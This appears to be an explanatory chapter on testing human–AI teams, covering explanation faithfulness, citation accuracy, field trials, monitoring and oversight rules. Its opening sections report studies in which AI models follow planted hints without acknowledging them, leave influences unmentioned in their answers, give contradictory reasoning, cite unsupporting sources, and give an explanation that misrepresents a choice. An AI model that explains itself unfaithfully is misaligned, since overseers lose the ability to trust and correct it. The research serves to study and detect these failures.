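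These checks can only rule a method out, because highlights that change when the network changes may still mark the wrong pixels. Some explanation tools can also be manipulated into producing whatever explanation someone wants.

With language models that write out their reasoning, testers usually change the input:

1. They ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C.
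3. If the model switches to option C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In a 2025 test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged the hint least often, 35.5% of the time, when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

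These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a change in the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Even for the same 10,276 switched answers, two ways of classifying the reasoning gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Designers can use a hint test to compare models under identical conditions, but the result isn't a fixed property of a model.

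Which text the user sees also matters. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

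Information that nobody typed into the chat can also influence an AI that reads email or documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences and checked whether each model's reasoning mentioned deciding to tailor the answer to those preferences. In one scenario, about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the clue was either a summary of the user's political views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model could infer them. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

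All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Suppose half of an AI's answers follow such a clue, and its reasoning records this in 80% of those cases when the clue is in the user's message but 30% when it comes from a tool. The share of all answers with an unrecorded influence then rises from 10% to 35%. Designers of an AI that reads email should therefore put their test clues in emails.

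Reasoning can be unfaithful without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a plausible argument each time. Rates of such contradictions reached 13% among models in commercial use, but were only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The same Claude model acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in the other test, so a good score on one measure of faithfulness doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

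Researchers also dispute what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider a fact, and the reasoning might then accurately report the role of that fact. The paper also shows that some traces that fail the hint test are faithful by other measures.

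Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each reasoning step directly. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps looked almost alike because both raised the possibility of an earlier error. One had no effect, but the other identified a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best achievable accuracy. The experiments mainly used small models on mathematics problems and did not test human readers. Still, they give designers reason to doubt that a person with one minute to read a long trace will know which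 steps the answer depended on.

### Do the cited sources support the claim?

Someone who opens a source cited by an AI wants to confirm a claim, and may not care whether the AI relied on that source. Testers therefore check whether the source exists, whether a passage in it supports the claim, and whether the source is reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that covers all three checks.

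Two common scores for citations are the share of citations that support their claims and the share of claims that have a supporting citation. These scores can differ widely. Suppose an AI writes a report with 20 claims and cites one source each for ten of them. If nine of those sources support their claims, 90% of the citations are correct, but only 45% of the claims have support.

Published results vary too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Perplexity's agent did worst, with 97.5% of its statements unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, in which citation accuracy was 78%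 for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. All these figures describe products from 2025 or earlier, and the methods differ, so a designer can't use them to rank current systems.

Because reports can contain hundreds of claims, testers often have a language model check the citations. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, has a model sort the citations for each claim into supporting and non-supporting. If only a source's title is available, the model counts the source as supporting when the title suggests it is probably relevant. This rule is lenient, since a paper titled "Flood damage to roads in Nepal" might contradict the claim that cites it.

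The checker therefore needs its own test, which could be based on Adebayo's method. Testers could shuffle the citations within a report so that most claims have the wrong source. If the score barely falls, the checker is probably responding to the general topic rather than the content of the sources.

Numbers are especially hard to check. *Beyond fabrication* deals with papers written by AI research agents. The agents' results may fill thousands of machine-written entries, where the same value appears for several different quantities. A checker that searches for "0.87" may find it and approve the claim, even though the number comes from a different experiment.

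A source can also support a claim but be of little practical use. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that autonomous systems have practical value only if checking their work takes much less effort than producing it. A link to a 300-page report may pass every automated check, but a volunteer with 30 seconds can't use it. Testers should also record how long people take to find the supporting passage.

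### Can people predict what the AI will do?

An explanation that reveals how an AI decides should help people predict the AI's answers to similar cases. In a prediction test, participants see one case and the AI's answer, then predict its answer to a slightly different case. Testers compare participants' accuracy with and without the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a version in which five language models made the predictions. Most of the cases were short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the second case differed from the first in one or two details. The researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

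Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so an increase from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

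But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the death tolls were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become uninformative as models improve and stop following hints. The models Young tested still followed them, switching to the wrong hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases on average. A designer can use both methods, since they detect different problems. For example, GPT-5.2's explanation contained no hint to acknowledge, but it gave a false idea of what the model would do next.

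An explanation that helps an AI predictor may not help people much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On a wider set of explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI predictor and about 15 for a stronger one. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

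### Training an algorithm on what the participant would see

Trials with people are expensive, so designers may want to discard features that could not possibly help. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. For each feature, they trained a machine-learning algorithm on exactly the information a participant would see and the right answers to the participant's task, then tested it on new cases. This simulated user shows only whether the information is sufficient for the task. It doesn't imitate a person, unlike the language-model users described earlier.

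One study compared three ways of explaining a prediction model. LIME fits a simple model to the AI's behaviour around one case, SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features, and a GAM is itself a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. One task was to say whether raising a feature such as a person's age would raise the model's output. The other was to say whether the model's training data contained a particular fault, where missing ages had been filled in with the average. For each task, 20 online workers tried each version.

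| Explanation | Effect of a feature: algorithm | Effect of a feature: people | Faulty data: algorithm | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm correctly identified which explanations would help people most. It also showed that the best explanation depends on the task. LIME was clearly the best for one task and the worst of the three for the other. But small differences in the algorithm's performance did not carry over to people. On the first task, the algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, whereas people did slightly worse.

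People also scored far below the algorithm, even with the best explanations. Lack of practice is unlikely to be the main reason, because the algorithm reached 92.9% with LIME after only four training examples, while people practised on 15. The algorithm uses every number it receives, whereas a person may misread a chart, skip it, or trust a first impression over it. The algorithm's success therefore shows that the information contains the answer, but people may still fail to find it.

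A negative result is more useful for screening than a positive one. Suppose the food-delivery developers train an algorithm to tell right labels from wrong ones using the photograph, the label and the highlighted areas. If it does no better with the highlights than without them, the highlights probably add nothing that would help a volunteer catch errors. They might still help a volunteer who has knowledge the algorithm lacks, such as what a local bridge looks like after heavy rain.

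### An agent that explains itself to a critic

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) proposes using explanations to test the AI itself. An AI agent explains its behaviour, and a critic (a person or a program) accepts or rejects the explanation. The agent uses this feedback to correct its goals.

Their example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone. The car could therefore have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for every object, including plastic bags. All four rules fit the recordings perfectly, so a test on similar recordings could not show which one the car had learned.

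The critic asks the car to explain how it values stopping for a person with dogs. The car gives a weight of 0.5 to the combination of pedestrian and dogs but only 0.15 to dogs alone. The low second weight reveals a risk that the car won't stop for a stray dog, even though nobody has shown it one. The critic rejects the explanation, the car offers another based on a different rule, and the critic picks the better of the two. The car discards the rules that conflict with this choice, and the process repeats until its explanations pass every test.

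If the agent's goal is a simple weighted sum of features, each comparison between two randomly generated explanations removes about half of the remaining ambiguity about the goal. Removing x% of the initial ambiguity therefore takes about log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons, which rounds up to four for 90% and seven for 99%. In five small simulated domains, goals learned with this method were more accurate in new situations than goals learned from recordings alone.

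The proposal relies on a critic who recognises correct reasoning and on faithful explanations. The case study could guarantee faithfulness because software calculated the weights directly from the agent's goals. Mahmud and colleagues hope to extend the method to explanations in ordinary language, which lack this guarantee. A critic would probably have accepted GPT-5.2's stated preference for not taking active measures, without learning what it did when the men and women changed places.

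### Does the feature improve the team's decisions?

A proxy task, such as predicting the AI's next answer, stands in for the real work because it is easier to run. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, warned against relying on such tasks or on users' opinions.

Proxy tasks can mislead because they change what people pay attention to. Participants who must predict the software's label have good reason to study its explanation, but a volunteer doing the real task, deciding whether a road is flooded, can accept the label without reading the explanation. In the experiment on source links described earlier, most participants never opened a link.

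Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness. People don't notice the errors they miss, so a volunteer who accepts ten wrong labels because of a clear, friendly explanation may give it the highest rating. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly improved, and people in the GPT-5 experiment preferred solution formats that made errors harder to find. Ratings can still show that a feature is annoying or confusing, which matters because people may switch it off.

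The more direct test is to randomly assign people to do the real task with or without the feature and measure their catch and false-override rates. A third group could receive explanations taken from other cases. If this group does as well as the group given the real ones, the benefit comes from having something to read or from being slowed down, and a simpler design might achieve the same.

### How many cases does a trial need?

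Suppose the developers hope that a new feature will raise the catch rate from 40% to 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size (80% power), and they will use a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the feature has no effect. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of AI errors that each group must see. In it, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.5 is the average of the two catch rates:

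n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The number of ordinary cases this takes depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| Rise in catch rate | AI errors per group | Cases per group, 90% accurate AI | Cases per group, 99% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 97 | 970 | 9,700 |
| 40% to 50% | 388 | 3,880 | 38,800 |

At 30 seconds per case, 970 cases take about eight hours and 9,700 take about 81, and the trial needs two groups. Showing that anyone can catch an AI's mistakes gets harder as the AI improves.

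The formula assumes independent judgements, but judgements by the same volunteer may be correlated because some people check more carefully than others. If each volunteer judges ten AI errors and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number of errors per group grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 184.

Detecting a rise in false overrides takes even more cases. With a 90% accurate AI, a 20-point rise in the catch rate brings no net benefit if the false-override rate rises by more than 20/9, or about 2.2, points. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.2% with the same power would take more than 1,800 correct AI answers per group, about twice as many as 970 cases contain. A trial just large enough to show that people catch more errors could therefore miss a rise in false overrides that cancels the benefit.

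### Planting errors

Testers can save time by adding wrong answers. If half the answers are wrong, each group needs only 194 cases to see 97 errors, but those cases include only 97 right answers. If people wrongly override five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the false-override rate runs from about 2% to 12%, which is much too wide to rule out a 2.2-point rise.

Planting errors also changes how people behave. In the cost-benefit account of checking, a check is worth ten times as much when the AI is wrong in 10% of cases as when it is wrong in 1%. Volunteers who keep finding errors have good reason to look harder, and may also start rejecting right answers. The trial could then overestimate both the rate of caught errors and the rate of rejected right answers. A few minutes of practice with a more accurate AI might not fix this, because people can take a while to adjust, as the chess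 players described earlier did when their advice got worse.

The planted errors may also differ from the software's own. A tester who changes "dry" to "flooded" at random will produce many absurd-looking labels, whereas the software's errors tend to involve shadows, glare and muddy water. It is better to collect real errors from a large set of past cases and show them more often than they would normally occur, although people will still see too many errors.

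Testers can measure how the frequency of errors affects the catch rate by giving different groups different shares of wrong answers, such as 50%, 10% and 2%. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 45% to 30% as errors become rarer, the 50% group's result is a poor guide to a system that errs once in a hundred cases. If the rate stays level, the smaller trial is more credible. The 2% group needs 4,850 cases to see 97 errors, so this check uses up much of the time saved by planting errors.

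Testers can also plant a few wrong labels during ordinary work, where volunteers see them among hundreds of correct ones. They should tell volunteers beforehand that this may happen, even though the warning may make the volunteers more careful. The software has to remove every planted label before it reaches the planner, because otherwise a volunteer who misses one would send a real drone to the wrong place.

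## What evidence is needed before and after a team goes into use?

A test of an explanation feature may take a few days, but the team that uses the feature may work together for years. During that time, managers reorganise the work around the AI, people gain or lose skills, and developers replace the software. Field trials in breast screening, colonoscopy and software development have measured some of these changes.

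### Breast screening with fewer readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested an arrangement in which, according to Lund University, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to examine. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI.

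The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rate was 12% lower in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just within the researchers' preset limit of a 20% increase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that radiologists found more cancers at screening with the AI, while their reading workload fell by 44%.

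| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A short laboratory study could have tested whether the AI's marks help radiologists find cancers in a set of images, but not whether a screening programme can safely drop the second reader for many women. That depends on which women's images the AI sends to a single reader and on what happens to those women over the next two years.

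The follow-up also helps to interpret the higher sensitivity. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found during follow-up otherwise. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis. The trial also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show complementarity, and it cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the sorting.

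Laboratory studies are still useful for learning what happens when the AI is wrong, which good average performance can hide. In one experiment Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than with a real product, so the experiment does not predict how well a screening programme would perform overall.

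In another experiment, ten radiologists working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39% when they used the AI. In the MASAI arrangement, only one reader might examine the scan of such a cancer, because the AI could score it as low risk. The trial's overall result suggests that the AI's help with other cancers outweighed any such losses. A hospital should still record the AI's misses separately, since a new version of the software could miss more cancers.

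### Working without the AI

Hospitals also need to know how well their doctors work when the AI is unavailable. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared these with procedures from the three months before the software arrived.

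According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 procedures without the AI. A short study comparing procedures with and without the AI would have missed this decline or, worse, counted it as a benefit of the AI. Suppose the doctors found adenomas in 30% of procedures with the AI. The gain would be 7.6 percentage points over their current unaided rate, but only 1.6 over their original rate.

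The Polish study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so a change in patients or the time of year might explain some of the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

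| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose software fails for an afternoon, and the Norwegian result to a hospital that stops using the software.

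The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last-phase procedures took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a decline.

A third study followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in procedures without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about this study, calls the result reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the system. The evidence does not establish that AI generally erodes this skill, but it justifies measuring people's unaided performance before they start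 using AI and at regular intervals afterwards.

The Norwegian trial also casts doubt on how much the AI helps in everyday use. In an earlier randomised trial with 685 patients, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The experienced Norwegian doctors had no detectable benefit. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted, since much of the earlier gain was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. But Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing and its false alarms tiring. People can tolerate such annoyances during a short laboratory test and then ignore the software at work.

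### Developers who refuse to work without AI

When people come to depend on the AI, those who benefit most may refuse to join a field trial group that has to work without it. This happened to METR, which evaluates AI systems. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced software developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach notes in a blog post on the trial that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

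METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts 30 of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the others. Using AI saves 45 of the 200 hours, or 22.5%. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

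Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers did other work while an AI agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, and a comparison of times doesn't measure this.

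Selection also affected the tasks in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The results remain good evidence about the tasks that the developers did submit. The same participant warned against still citing the result three months later, since newer models needed much less guidance.

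METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent this, but even more developers might refuse to take part. Surveys avoid both problems but rely on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in 2025.

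Even an accurate measure of speed may fail to show how much people gain from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) therefore tried to measure how much more value they create with AI rather than how much faster they work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week. That appears to save a great deal of time, but the researcher might never have built the display by hand, and it may not be worth a week's work.

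Developers of other human–AI teams should measure how people work without the AI before introducing it. Once people have reorganised their work around it, a fair comparison group may no longer exist.

### How an update can harm a team

Evidence about a team also goes out of date when the software changes. MASAI's final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, which is a long time for an AI product to stay the same. Retesting the new AI alone would not be enough, because Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make its team less accurate. People learn when to trust the old version, and the new one may make errors in cases they no longer check.

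Suppose, for example, that a volunteer uses the image-labelling software that fails in fog. She accepts every label it gives to clear images and labels the foggy ones herself, getting 80% of those right. An update then corrects the software's labels for most foggy images but introduces a few errors in clear ones.

| | Clear images right, out of 900 | Foggy images right, out of 100 | AI alone | Team |
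|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | 0 | 90% | 98% |
| New version | 870 | 70 | 94% | 95% |

The AI improves by four points, but the team gets three points worse. The volunteer ignores the AI's labels in fog, so she doesn't benefit from their improvement, and she accepts all 30 of the new errors.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 870/900, or 96.7%. An update that fixed 40 foggy images and broke nothing would also bring the AI to 94%, but its compatibility would be 100% and the team would stay at 98%. Developers can calculate compatibility from stored images, without volunteers. They can also train the new version to avoid errors that the old one did not make.

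Even when the figure is high, the team needs a new trial with people. If the volunteer hears that the software now works in fog, she may start accepting its labels on foggy images. With the update that corrected 40 of those labels, she would then get 40 foggy images right instead of 80.

People change how they work even when the software stays the same. Some developers told METR that they had begun to choose different kinds of task to suit AI agents' strengths, so a trial on the old mix of tasks would no longer describe their work. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) say it is still an open question how often to repeat tests of human oversight, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test.

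### Monitoring a team at work

Someone has to notice when a team gets worse between trials, and the people on the team may be badly placed to do so. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked its predictions for 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez observes that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily judge how a model performs across a population.

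Sánchez proposes tracking how often people override the AI, but adds that researchers have yet to test this as a safety measure. The override rate is easy to collect but, like other measures of agreement, it doesn't show whether people are right to agree or disagree with the AI. Suppose software labels 1,000 roads as wet or dry and gets 900 right. Volunteers correct 60 of its errors and wrongly override 45 right labels, which makes 105 overrides and leaves 915 correct labels. If they later correct only 30 errors and wrongly override 75 right labels, there are still 105 overrides, but only 855 labels are correct.

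To detect this change, someone has to find out which labels were right. A specialist could recheck a random sample with newer photographs or reports from the ground. In the earlier simulation of the food-delivery team, two volunteers let about four wrong labels out of 400 reach the planner each night, or 1%. At that rate, the specialist would expect to find about three errors in a weekly sample of 300 labels. If the volunteers caught only 40% of wrong labels instead of 80%, the specialist would expect to find about nine.

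The organisation could investigate whenever the specialist finds seven or more missed errors. This rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks and detect the halved catch rate in 79% of weeks when it occurs. The calculation counts only errors that the volunteers miss, so the specialist should also count correct labels that they change to wrong ones.

### Records and responsibility

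Such checks depend on good records. For each label, the food-delivery team's log should contain the image, the software version, what the volunteer saw on the screen and for how long, and the volunteer's answer. Without the software version, an investigator could not tell whether an update had caused a run of errors. The log should also record which later decisions used the label. The HAC-ER researchers built this provenance record into their disaster-response system.

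A record of events may still be a poor guide to who was responsible. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, explain that the operators had enough time to examine the radar tracks, conclude that they were not missiles and stop the attack. A log would show that the operators did nothing, but not that the Army had trained them to trust the system instead of questioning it.

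The system's testers had also covered too few situations before the war. They had used a few test interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that had not occurred in the tests.

Razin and Alexander add that many factors contributed and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths. This makes it hard to divide the blame. Suppose an investigator replays the loss of a food package three times, each time correcting either the software's label, the tired volunteer's mistake or the overlong shift. If each correction saves the package, all three factors mattered, but the investigator still can't tell whether the developer, the volunteer or the manager should answer for the loss. An organisation has to decide that by agreeing on duties in advance,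 such as who must limit the length of shifts.

According to Sánchez, doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a right one. By September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Daniel Sokol, the ethicist who reported this, advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice other than that the AI gave it. These notes would also help a hospital learn why its doctors miss errors, although writing them takes time.

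### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also provide the system in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

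These rules do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

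Article 14 is about the team as well as the AI, because testing the AI alone cannot show that people oversee it effectively. But it does not set a minimum catch rate or require a trial with users. Langer and colleagues describe two ways companies might show that they comply. A checklist could cover whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would measure whether overseers notice the AI's errors and override them correctly while monitoring it for a set period. The checklist costs companies little, but a team could pass it and still miss most errors. The test is much better evidence, but it requires expertise that small firms may lack. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear.

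The European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The privacy association IAPP warns that an organisational chart is not enough evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and documenting what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, and what happens when the AI behaves abnormally. This evidence is mostly about people's roles rather than how well they perform them.

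EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation cover both assistance to a person and human–AI teaming, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* lists human factors among their subjects, alongside assurance of the AI itself. The specifications are not yet binding. EASA (2026) presented them to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026. EASA also planned a further proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

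In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. One principle is that developers should focus on the performance of the human–AI team, not just the model. This calls for evidence about the team, but the principles are guidance and do not specify how large a study should be or what result is good enough.

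Razin and Alexander, who worked in defence research and the Pentagon's operational test office, similarly argue that testers cannot assess a system's trustworthiness separately from its users or settle it with a single test. They report that the office identified in its own plan a need for better ways to assess AI-enabled systems in operation.

### An assurance case for the disaster-response team

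None of these texts specifies how to combine a proof, a simulation and a user study into one decision. An assurance case can do this by breaking the overall claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use into smaller claims, and giving the evidence for each. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, similarly describe a certifier's job as arguing from evidence that a system will behave as intended. They also want this checking to continue throughout the system's working life.

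For the food-delivery team, the overall claim might be that two trained volunteers and a particular version of the software can choose drop sites safely from up to 400 images a night. The thresholds below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Retest after |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never receives a drop site whose label nobody has confirmed | model checking, with any counterexample replayed on the real planner | a change to the planner or to how it recovers from a lost radio link |
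| The software mislabels no more than 5% of images | tests on images from past disasters, scored separately for fog, glare and muddy water | a new software version, camera or region |
| Volunteers catch at least 70% of wrong labels and spoil no more than 1% of right ones | a user study with full-length shifts, volunteers in pairs and the software's own errors | a new software version, screen, training course or shift length |
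| The team can keep up when images arrive in bursts or a volunteer is absent | simulation, using rates from the user study, followed by one exercise at the heaviest load | a workload outside the range of the simulation |
| Volunteers can still label images when the software fails | sessions without the software, before its introduction and every three months | a clear fall in accuracy |
| Every package lands within ten metres of an approved point | test flights in the permitted weather | a new drone, a heavier package or a change to the navigation software |
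| Food reaches the people who need it | a field exercise, then visits to a random sample of deliveries | a different kind of disaster or signs of false reports |
| Investigators can trace a bad delivery to its causes | a drill in which they search the log for a planted error | a change to the log or a large increase in data |

Five full nights would give the user study 2,000 images, about 100 of them with wrong labels. If volunteers caught 80 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 71% to 87%, which supports the claim of at least 70%. If volunteers spoiled ten of the roughly 1,900 right labels, the interval for that rate would run from about 0.3% to just under 1%. Both intervals assume independent judgements, so the developers should spread the images over many volunteers.

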